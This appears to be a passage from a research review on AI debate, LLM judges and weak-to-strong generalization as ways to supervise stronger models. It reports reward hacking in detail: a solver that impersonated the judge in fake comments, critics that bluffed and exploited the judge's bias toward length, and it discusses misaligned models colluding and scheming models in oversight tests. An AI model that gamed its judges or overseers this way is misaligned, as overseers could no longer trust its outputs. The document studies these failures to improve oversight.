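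AI juries did worse when all the members were the same model. Carro and colleagues gave a bare majority of each panel either the true or the false general belief. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not do significantly better than panels of three. Requiring three copies to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. During discussion, a judge in the minority often gave in to the majority, and judges who had been right gave in more often than those who had been wrong.

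Discussion did help panels of seven judges that mixed models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered.

The weak results from identical judges are easier to understand from how closely their errors match. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries made up of copies of a Qwen3 model, on one set of judging tasks. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ judges are worth is

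$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With $\rho = 0.95$, seven judges are worth 1.04 votes. Mixing models helps only up to a point. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), as the title indicates, a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. The best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel, because the majority diluted its vote with weaker ones that repeated one another's mistakes.

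### Debaters that nobody had trained to win

These experiments show that a judge can learn something from a stronger model by reading its arguments, provided the judge can check the important step. They provide less evidence about whether debate makes a model report what it knows. Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all assigned the correct answer to one debater, which did not need to know the answer was correct, so their results concern whether a judge recognises the truth when someone argues for it. Elasky and colleagues come closer to testing latent knowledge, because their critic had to decide for itself whether the answer was right, and the judge's verdicts improved only when the critic was good at this.

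None of these studies trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did so with reinforcement learning. Khan and colleagues came closest by selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments, which made judges more accurate. But choosing among 16 drafts applies much weaker optimisation pressure than thousands of rounds of training, in which a debater could discover arguments it would never have produced when simply asked to argue. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-written research, where optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

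The dishonest debaters may also have been unusually bad at lying. Developers train chat models to be truthful, and Jiang and colleagues note that such models often refuse to argue for a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters to keep to a consistent position because they expected both sides to drift towards the same one. Some of debate's apparent advantage could therefore come from truthfulness training weakening the dishonest side's arguments.

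Training would presumably reduce that reluctance, but it would also improve the honest side, whose critics could learn to present a flaw in a form that a particular judge will check. Tests with untrained debaters can't show which side would gain more. A debater trained with the security engineers as judges might learn that they never question the encryption library and base its whole defence on the library. Its opponent would then have to learn how to get the engineers to check it.

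## Debate as a training signal at Google DeepMind

Tests with untrained debaters could not show whether learning to win would favour the honest side. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported an experiment that trained both sides. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdict is the reward. A model trained on the verdict alone got better at mathematics for a while, then learned to fool the judge and got worse. The same model trained against a critic reached a slightly higher accuracy and kept it.

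### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters. It wrote a solution to a mathematics problem as the solver, then argued against that solution as the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. The problems resembled those from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and the researchers kept half of them for validation.

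The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it. The model could reason privately before each turn, and the judge saw only the problem and the debaters' visible text.

Every problem had a correct answer, but the researchers used the answers only to measure progress because they wanted to imitate tasks without an answer key. The exception was a comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives the example of writing code that is easy to maintain and also passes its tests. Some AI agents also produce millions of tokens in a single attempt at a task, which is too much for people to rate quickly.

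### One step of training

1. The system picks a problem and randomly chooses whether to train the solver's turn or the critic's.
2. For the solver's turn, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each. For the critic's turn, it writes one solution and several critiques of it.
3. The judge reads each debate eight times and votes each time on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
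4. The training algorithm updates the model using only the turn chosen in the first step, so that text that earned more reward becomes more likely.

About half of each batch trains the solver, and the other half trains the critic. A critique over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. A debater that formats its private reasoning wrongly gets a reward of −1, and a solution without a clearly marked final answer also gets a negative reward.

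The critic's instructions conflicted with its reward. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward when all eight votes went to the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

The team accepts a critic that lies, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. It compares the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. On this view, training succeeds if correct solutions survive the critic's arguments more often than wrong ones do.

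### Measuring how well the judge does

A rising reward could mean that the solver is getting better or that the judge is getting easier to fool. The researchers therefore also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $a$ is the share the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share that are both correct and accepted. The MCC is 0 if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, since $b$ then equals $ac$, and 1 if every verdict is right.

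Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.69. After more training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The share it accepts has risen from 69% to 92%, and its MCC has fallen to 0.29. Its accuracy has fallen only from 87% to 74%, because a judge that accepts almost everything is usually right when most solutions are correct.

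MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal exploitation by either debater. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in MCC. MCC could also fall without exploitation, if a better solver made only subtle mistakes that were harder to spot. In the baseline run without a critic, however, reward rose while both MCC and the solver's accuracy fell, which an improving solver would not explain.

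### Peak accuracy and the 45% figure

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of declining. The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

This gap starts from the baseline's peak, whereas the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments starts from the weak supervisor's accuracy. Starting from the judge's own 66.7% gives much higher figures:

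| What the solver was rewarded for | Peak validation accuracy | Gap recovered, starting from the baseline | Gap recovered, starting from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

Neither column is comparable with OpenAI's results. The 45% excludes the baseline's gain over the judge. The last column uses the judge's accuracy at solving problems, but the solver learned from the judge's verdicts on finished solutions, and a model may be better at one task than the other.

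The two-point difference is small, and the researchers consider debate's stable accuracy more important. They found each run's peak by checking against correct answers, which a developer with a real fuzzy task would not have. That developer might stop training the baseline long after its peak, whereas stopping late with debate would lower accuracy only slightly.

The analysis gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but this figure is overconfident because the analysis treats several attempts at one problem as independent. It pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and compares them with a single run on correct answers. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning. But when the researchers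 matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%, so the stable accuracy afterwards is harder to attribute to slow learning.

### What the solver learned without a critic

The baseline solver learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solution, in comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge checked less.

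In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The task was to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon if letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The solver counted the ways letters 1 to 7 could remain and answered $2^7 = 128$. It added that the critic "can't find flaws" and called the problem an "Easy win". The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

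The solver had assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. But if $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of $k+1$ points in the order or may already be finished, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

A critic could have pointed out that assumption in one sentence. In a debate run, another solver tried to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic objected that the claimed minimum was impossible, because the three numbers would have to solve an equation with only one real solution. The objection was correct, and the judge ruled against the solver. Like the useful critiques in tests with untrained debaters, it was short and gave the judge something specific to check.

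Simpler changes did not have this effect. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the solver hacked the judge faster than the baseline solver did. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

### Better judges are harder to fool

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own verdicts fails because a judge's opinion of an answer it has been shown does not reliably track correctness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar problem with separate judges, in small models trained on school mathematics without a critic. The results for a half-billion-parameter solver show how much the judge matters:

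| Judge | Share of solutions accepted, before and after training | Solver's accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

All these judges were larger than the solver, so a model can learn to exploit a judge that is not weaker than itself. According to Google DeepMind's paper, reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker. Across Wang's 12 pairings of solver and judge, how much the trained solver fooled the judge correlated more strongly with the judge's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones (−0.69) than with the judge's advantage over the solver (−0.30).

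A comparison Wang planned in advance is also evidence against the size of the gap as the explanation. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over its half-billion-parameter solver than a 7-billion judge had over a 1.5-billion solver. Yet during training, the 3-billion judge came 3.5 times sooner to accept half the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one pairing used a judge smaller than its solver, so the study provides little evidence about the case that most concerns Google DeepMind.

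### Why the critic had only 150 words

The critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge was swayed by length. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution before committing to anything, while the solver had to prepare for every possible attack.

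The solver has nothing to learn from if the critic always wins. When the judge rejects every solution with all eight votes, a correct solution earns the same reward as a wrong one.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three kept training stable, with similar peak accuracy. The critic still used bold text and capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won a majority of the votes.

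The researchers think debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it also shortens honest objections. A critic might need more than 150 words to explain how several harmless-looking functions leak data together. If the limit cut that explanation short, the security engineers would see a weak objection to an unsafe program.

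### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with partly different results. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their solver also became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

The two results are compatible, because a solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, so that it accepts only 10% of correct ones and 4% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns more reward on average than a wrong one. The solver keeps learning as long as some difference remains. The verdicts themselves would be much less useful to a developer who wanted to rely on them, for example to approve programs.

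The experiments also differed in design. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that could already solve most of their problems, and its solutions were easy to judge. The Google DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. Google DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model, and trained all of the model's parameters. Its debaters had to learn both to solve problems and to find mistakes. Its word limits may matter more than any of these differences, since its own critic came to dominate the debate without them. Nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

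Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic needs training by using a substitute for training that requires less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, it had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Choosing the solution the judge rated highest approximates training the solver, and choosing the critique that lowered the judge's rating the most approximates training the critic.

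Choosing solutions to programming questions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the loss of accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critique brought no clear further gain, but the uncertainty was too large to rule one out. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. It concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the solver.

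The two methods may give different results because choosing among 50 drafts treats each question separately. In reinforcement learning, a solver can carry a trick from one problem to the next and learn over many steps what a fixed critic always misses.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

To test a judge that cannot solve the problems itself, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard one. Adding a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the solver helped further. The solver trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and only a critique.

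With the standard judge, the third turn did not help. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts in tests without training. The weakened judge may have benefited because its critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal let the solver respond, though it did so partly with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics.

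This experiment cannot settle the question Wang raised, because weakening the judge both made its verdicts worse and widened the gap between it and the solver.

Debate training can fail even with extra turns. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. Either the prover learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or the debates became uninformative. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient-based training can learn. They say the models' small size is not the only cause, but they did not train larger models to check.

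### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the researchers told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy was very low at first, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with the normal prompt.

This happened with and without a critic, so debate was not necessary to override the instruction. Solving the problem was probably an easier way for the solver to win than defending a wrong answer. As before, debate's advantages were a higher peak and a judge that remained more reliable.

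With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because its false claims persuaded the judge. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver reached roughly the same accuracy as with the normal prompts.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, but a model that had acquired the goal of deceiving people might keep it, or help its opponent deceive the judge. In a blog post, the team warns that models that are already misaligned could collude in this way, and recommends starting debate training before models become misaligned.

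### A critic that knew more than it could convey

Debate is supposed to bring out what a model knows, so the researchers tested whether the critic knew more than it had shown. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

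The model could therefore learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble communicating the difference. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn what worked. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, however, the judge had acquired most of the critic's knowledge.

The rules made the critic's job harder than in debate theory, where the critic can win by showing that one step is false. Here the judge ruled on the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning contains a mistake. After the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

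### Tricks that generalize

Training on rewards for correct answers produced a much larger gap between training and validation reward than training on the judge's verdicts did. A small gap means that what a model learned on its training problems also works on new ones, and for the baseline this included the ability to fool the judge.

The researchers repeated the runs with a fifth of the training data. The gap widened a lot for correct-answer rewards but only slightly for the baseline. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning to solve mathematics, because each problem may need its own idea, while a fake endorsement from the judge can be added to any solution. They warn that a model could learn to use a trick everywhere from even a few problems on which it works.

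This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was also small with debate, where the solver used few of these tricks. The researchers say they do not yet understand the difference.

Weak-to-strong training has the same vulnerability. OpenAI's student models quickly learned errors that depended only on a question's length, and a judge that favors confident language also makes errors that follow a pattern across questions. In reinforcement learning, the solver also searches for such patterns by trying many solutions and repeating whatever the judge accepts. Reward models trained on weak labels could be exploited in the same way, but OpenAI did not test this.

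## Combining the two: proposals and the experiments that tried them

Debate gives a judge better information, and weak-to-strong training is meant to keep a model from copying the mistakes the judge still makes. Developers could therefore use both on the same problem. Researchers have proposed about a dozen ways to do this but tested only a few, mostly on small models.

### Better labels first, then better generalization

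In December 2023, Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman models, listed eight ways to combine the two in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one, which extends recursive reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers with help from AI assistants. Developers then use weak-to-strong training to turn their most capable model into a reward model that predicts these preferences, and train agents on its scores.

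In the running example, before the security engineers compared two programs, an assistant would list each one's network connections. The engineers would then miss fewer faults, so the reward model would have fewer mistakes to learn. The engineers would still misjudge some programs, and weak-to-strong training would ideally keep the reward model from copying those misjudgments.

Another combination starts with people judging a set of debates. Developers use weak-to-strong training on these verdicts to produce a model that judges new debates, instead of training the debaters directly on the human verdicts. This addresses both the mistakes human judges make and their inability to read the many thousands of debates that training requires. The debates, in turn, show the model the evidence on both sides as it learns to judge.

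Leike's version of decomposition splits a task until the pieces cannot be split further. A reward model trained weak-to-strong on human preferences then supervises the work on those pieces. Decomposition has no opponent to catch a wrong answer on one of these pieces, so supervising them better would make the combined answer more reliable. Small pieces also suit weak-to-strong training because people can judge them more accurately than the whole task.

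Developers could also apply the methods in sequence, for example by training a model through weak-to-strong generalization and then using it as an assistant in oversight. Or they could divide the tasks between the methods, using assisted oversight where people can check the work and relying on generalization where checking is no easier than doing the task, where data are scarce, or where the model is given new kinds of questions after training.

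Leike estimated how far this might go. The target, which he described as a rough guess with large error bars, was models with up to about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude. One or two more could come from people's ability to judge work they could not have produced. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an earlier assistant, the difference between what paid workers could write and what they could evaluate was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. That would leave one or two orders of magnitude for debate and similar methods to cover.

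### Using each method to check the other

Two of the eight designs train a model with one method and test it with the other. In the first, developers would train the model with assisted oversight, then score it with a reward model trained weak-to-strong on human labels. In the second, they would train the model with such a reward model, then ask people to look for faults in its behaviour, with the model itself assisting them.

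Leike sees these tests as part of a larger set of consistency checks. A truthful model's answers should agree whether someone asks the whole question, asks about its parts, rewords it, or asks a copy of the model trained weak-to-strong. A model that passes every check is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", so developers would need enough checks to make consistent lying too difficult for their best model.

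This argument is weaker against a model that reports what people believe, because human beliefs are fairly consistent too. The copy trained on human labels may also have learned to predict the people who wrote them, in which case both models would classify the same unsafe program as safe. Christiano and colleagues looked for consistency checks that would expose such a model in the vault thought experiment, but found none that was sure to work.

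Adding checks also helps less if they fail in the same cases. If five checks each independently miss 20% of lies, only about 0.03% of lies escape all five. If all five depend on the same engineers' judgment, up to 20% could escape. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines shared failures across alignment methods, including debate and weak-to-strong training.

Disagreement between two models is also hard to interpret. If both are honest and 90% accurate, with independent errors, they will still disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions. Developers would have to sort the lies from many ordinary mistakes.

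### Critiques, confidence and added noise

Ansh Radhakrishnan proposed two more specific protocols. In one, a person asks the model to criticise two responses, then states which they prefer and how confident they are. Developers train a reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a loss that rewards the reward model for confidence. The critiques help the person notice flaws, and the training method reduces the influence of flaws the person still misses.

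In OpenAI's experiments, training only on confident labels helped when many labels were wrong but not when the labels were more accurate. Good critiques might therefore make the confidence filter unnecessary by improving the labels.

In the other protocol, a person splits a task and gives the parts to copies of a weak model. Developers add random noise to the combined answers and train a stronger model to imitate them, hoping it will learn something more robust than a simulation of the person and the weak model. One reason to doubt this is that, in theory, random noise in the labels only increases the error of simple linear students, though large networks may behave differently.

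Radhakrishnan also explains why few people had studied the methods together. Debate needs a weak model that can at least follow instructions, while weak-to-strong experiments are most informative when the two models differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisors, for example, could not have followed a debate with GPT-4.

Ansh recommends evaluating combinations by comparing them with each method alone in sandwiching experiments. The small model that stands in for the human supervisor may train on some correct labels, but no other model may see any. These experiments assume that the strong model is not scheming, or deliberately trying to defeat the oversight. To test whether a method works despite scheming, one team would secretly alter the strong model to undermine the method, and another team would have to show that the method still works. This test may be too strict for methods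 that read a model's activations, because the attacking team could rearrange those activations in ways that a real scheming model could not.

### Instructions that a person finds plausible

Imitative generalization, one of the methods that Christiano and colleagues considered for the vault, combines the two approaches more closely. Beth Barnes described it in 2021 in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. In weak-to-strong training, the network's inductive bias determines how it generalizes to questions that people cannot answer, whereas imitative generalization leaves this step to people.

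Barnes uses the example of labelling photographs by breed of dog. All the huskies in the labelled photographs are on snow, but some in the unlabelled photographs are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" fits the labelled photographs, but so does "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom", and a network might learn either rule. People who have never heard of huskies would still find the first rule more plausible.

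The method searches for a set of written instructions $z$ that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that a person following them would give to the correct label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$. Both rules do equally well on the sum, so the choice between them depends on which one the person finds more plausible.

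1. People rate a sample of instructions and labels, and models learn to predict these ratings.
2. A search finds the instructions with the highest total. Because the search keeps reaching new instructions, people rate some of those too, and the models train on the new ratings.
3. People use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to do the same for the rest.

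The models only have to imitate people on the kind of question they trained on. For the security engineers, $z$ might be a manual of warning signs drawn from thousands of past attacks, which they would use to judge programs they could not have judged before.

Such a manual could be far too long to read. Barnes suggests that debate or amplification could help people find the parts that bear on a question, and debaters could point out claims that make the manual implausible. The manual would also help debate. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes imagines two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem with energies or with forces. One has learned that energies usually work better, but only from trying many problems, and has no other argument for it. To prove it in a debate, they would have to go through those problems again each time the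 question came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and records the lesson in $z$.

The main difficulty is finding a form for $z$ that can hold everything a network could learn and that people can still understand. Barnes doubts that text could explain how proteins fold. Another option is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes could wrongly call a snow detector a "husky detector" and the network would still fit the labelled photographs, but a person might notice that the detector takes no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents the method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and Barnes said in the interview that no version so far seemed likely to work.

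### When background knowledge helped and debate did not

An early experiment tested the simplest combination, in which a strong model helps a weak one label data and then learns from the labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used SciQ, a set of school science questions. The weak teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with no training on the task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model served as both assistant and student.

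| Help given to the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge from the 7B model | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| The same, averaged over 11 runs | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| One round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background facts made the teacher more accurate, but debate made it slightly less accurate than it was with no help. In one case, the teacher had to judge whether "hydrogen" was the right answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies. It correctly rejected the answer when working alone, but accepted it after reading explanations for and against.

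Sang and colleagues suggest that the arguments were too long and complicated for such a small model, and that the debaters, which were base models, followed instructions poorly. They also suggest that debate may suit subjective questions better than factual ones. This last explanation is less convincing, because debate has helped judges with factual questions in other experiments.

With background knowledge, the teacher improved by 7.3 points but the student improved by only 2.2. When the student saw five labelled examples in its prompt instead of training on the labels, its accuracy rose by just 0.2 points, from 81.9% to 82.1%.

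A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student either. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, Sang and colleagues combined several teachers in two ways. Teachers that read different layers of the same network reached 71.9% together, and teachers trained on different samples of the data reached 71.4%. But the largest student did better with the second group, reaching 73.8%, than with the first, where it reached 73.1%. The difference is small, but it agrees with the theory of Li and Cai. They show that weighting supervisors by their own errors can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

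### Four readers of four debates

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) obtained a better result by training the weak model to read debates. For each question, two copies of Qwen-14B argued over three turns about whether a proposed answer was correct. Lang, Huang and Li then fine-tuned Qwen-7B, the weak model, on the questions, the transcripts and the correct labels. They trained four such models, each on different debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions on new questions. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen-14B on these averages.

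The four tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA), and human preferences between chatbot responses from Anthropic's data:

| Task | Qwen-7B without debate | Student, plain weak labels | Student, labels from debate readers | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
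| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On SciQ, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{92.6 - 90.0}{93.4 - 90.0} = \frac{2.6}{3.4} \approx 76.5\%$$

Plain weak labels gave 44.1%. The improvement looks large partly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 3.4 points, so each third of a point in accuracy moves the PGR by about ten percentage points. The gaps on the other tasks range from 2.0 to 3.9 points.

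The preference result means very little. The supervisor scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and even the model trained on correct labels scored barely above it. The 70% PGR for this task comes from a gain of 1.4 points, but on a test of 2,000 such questions, luck alone would typically move a score by about 1.1 points.

The models are also close in ability, since the student has only twice as many parameters as its supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li avoided GPT-2 models because those models could not have used the debates, a difficulty Radhakrishnan had described. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the debaters were far more capable than the readers.

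### Where the improvement came from

Lang, Huang and Li also changed parts of the method one at a time. In consultancy, one copy of Qwen-14B argued for a randomly chosen answer. In market-making, it argued for whichever answer the plain Qwen-7B had rejected. These are the students' PGRs:

| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 44.1% | 51.3% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
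| Consultancy | 44.1% | 46.2% | 34.8% | 25.0% |
| Market-making | 47.1% | 41.0% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| One reader of one debate | 50.0% | 56.4% | 39.1% | 35.0% |
| Four readers of the same debate | 52.9% | 59.0% | 39.1% | 45.0% |
| Four readers of different debates | 76.5% | 69.2% | 56.5% | 70.0% |

One-sided arguments were no better on average than no arguments. A single debate raised the average PGR from 40% to 45%, and using four readers of the same debate raised it to 49%. Most of the improvement came from giving the readers different debates, which brought the average to 68%. Using fewer than four readers gave noticeably worse results, and using more than four added little. Debates longer than three turns reduced accuracy, apparently because Qwen-14B lost track of long transcripts.

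Four debates contain more of the 14B model's knowledge than one does, so the readers' labels may have been much better than those of the plain Qwen-7B. Lang, Huang and Li do not report the four readers' combined accuracy. If the readers were right on 92.6% of the SciQ questions, the student only matched them, and the whole improvement came from debate. If they were right on 91%, the student also generalized past their mistakes. The PGR cannot distinguish these cases, because it compares the student with a Qwen-7B that was given no debates.

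The readers had also learned from correct labels what a winning argument looks like. Such training is a fair way to imitate a human judge who already understands the subject, but Sang and colleagues' untrained teacher may better represent a judge who does not. The teachers also differed in size, so we cannot tell from the two experiments whether training or ability made debate useful.

### Weak critics and assisted annotators

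Experiments in 2026 tested other ways to divide the work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a strong model learns from a weak model's comments on its answers. The comments helped even before training, when the strong model only used them to revise. With 16 attempts at each question, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) found a correct answer to 83.8% of a set of hard science questions on its own and 90.4% with comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On an instruction-following test, the figures were 77.8% and 90.8%.

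Some of this gain may come from the chance to revise. When the researchers chose comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the instruction-following score was still 88.0%. On the science questions, such comments removed the whole gain, so the quality of the comments mattered more there.

After training, Phi-4's average score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A smaller model's score on science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. The researchers trained only on comments that led to a correct revised answer, so the method as tested needs an answer key. Without one, developers would need another way to tell good comments from bad ones.

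In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested SEAM, a method in which a strong model writes reasons for and against each response and a weak model makes the final choice. SEAM resembles Leike's design for assisted preferences, but uses a small model instead of a person. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the resulting labels and compared them with reward models trained on correct labels.

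On average, reward models trained with SEAM were 8.7 points less accurate than those trained on correct labels, while those from plain weak-to-strong training were only 1.0 point less accurate. SEAM sometimes did better on data from other sources. After training with SEAM on one set of helpfulness preferences, a Llama student beat its supervisor by 10.0 points on another set, compared with 1.5 points for plain training. But the SEAM student fell 15.7 points below its supervisor on the kind of data it had trained on. Together with the poor results of critic training in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, this suggests that help from a strong model can make a small model's labels worse.

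### Training against a reward model that learned from weak labels

Most of Leike's designs depend on a reward model trained using weak-to-strong generalization, and the essay notes that OpenAI had not yet studied how well such a model holds up under optimization.

A reward model that is accurate on a test set can still fail when another model is trained against it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model learns from one distribution of answers, but training against it produces a different one. Suppose a reward model judges 99.9% of answers correctly but gives the rest, which are bad, the highest scores. It would look almost perfect on a random test. But a developer who generated 1,000 answers and kept the one with the highest score would have a 63% chance of keeping a bad one, and reinforcement learning can search far more widely than that.

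Weak-to-strong training could help or hurt. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones were harder to fool, so a student that judges more accurately than its supervisor might also take longer to fool. But an agent can repeatedly exploit a systematic mistake that the student inherits. For example, if the reward model approves any program that uses the well-known encryption library, an agent that discovers this can get every later program approved by using the library.

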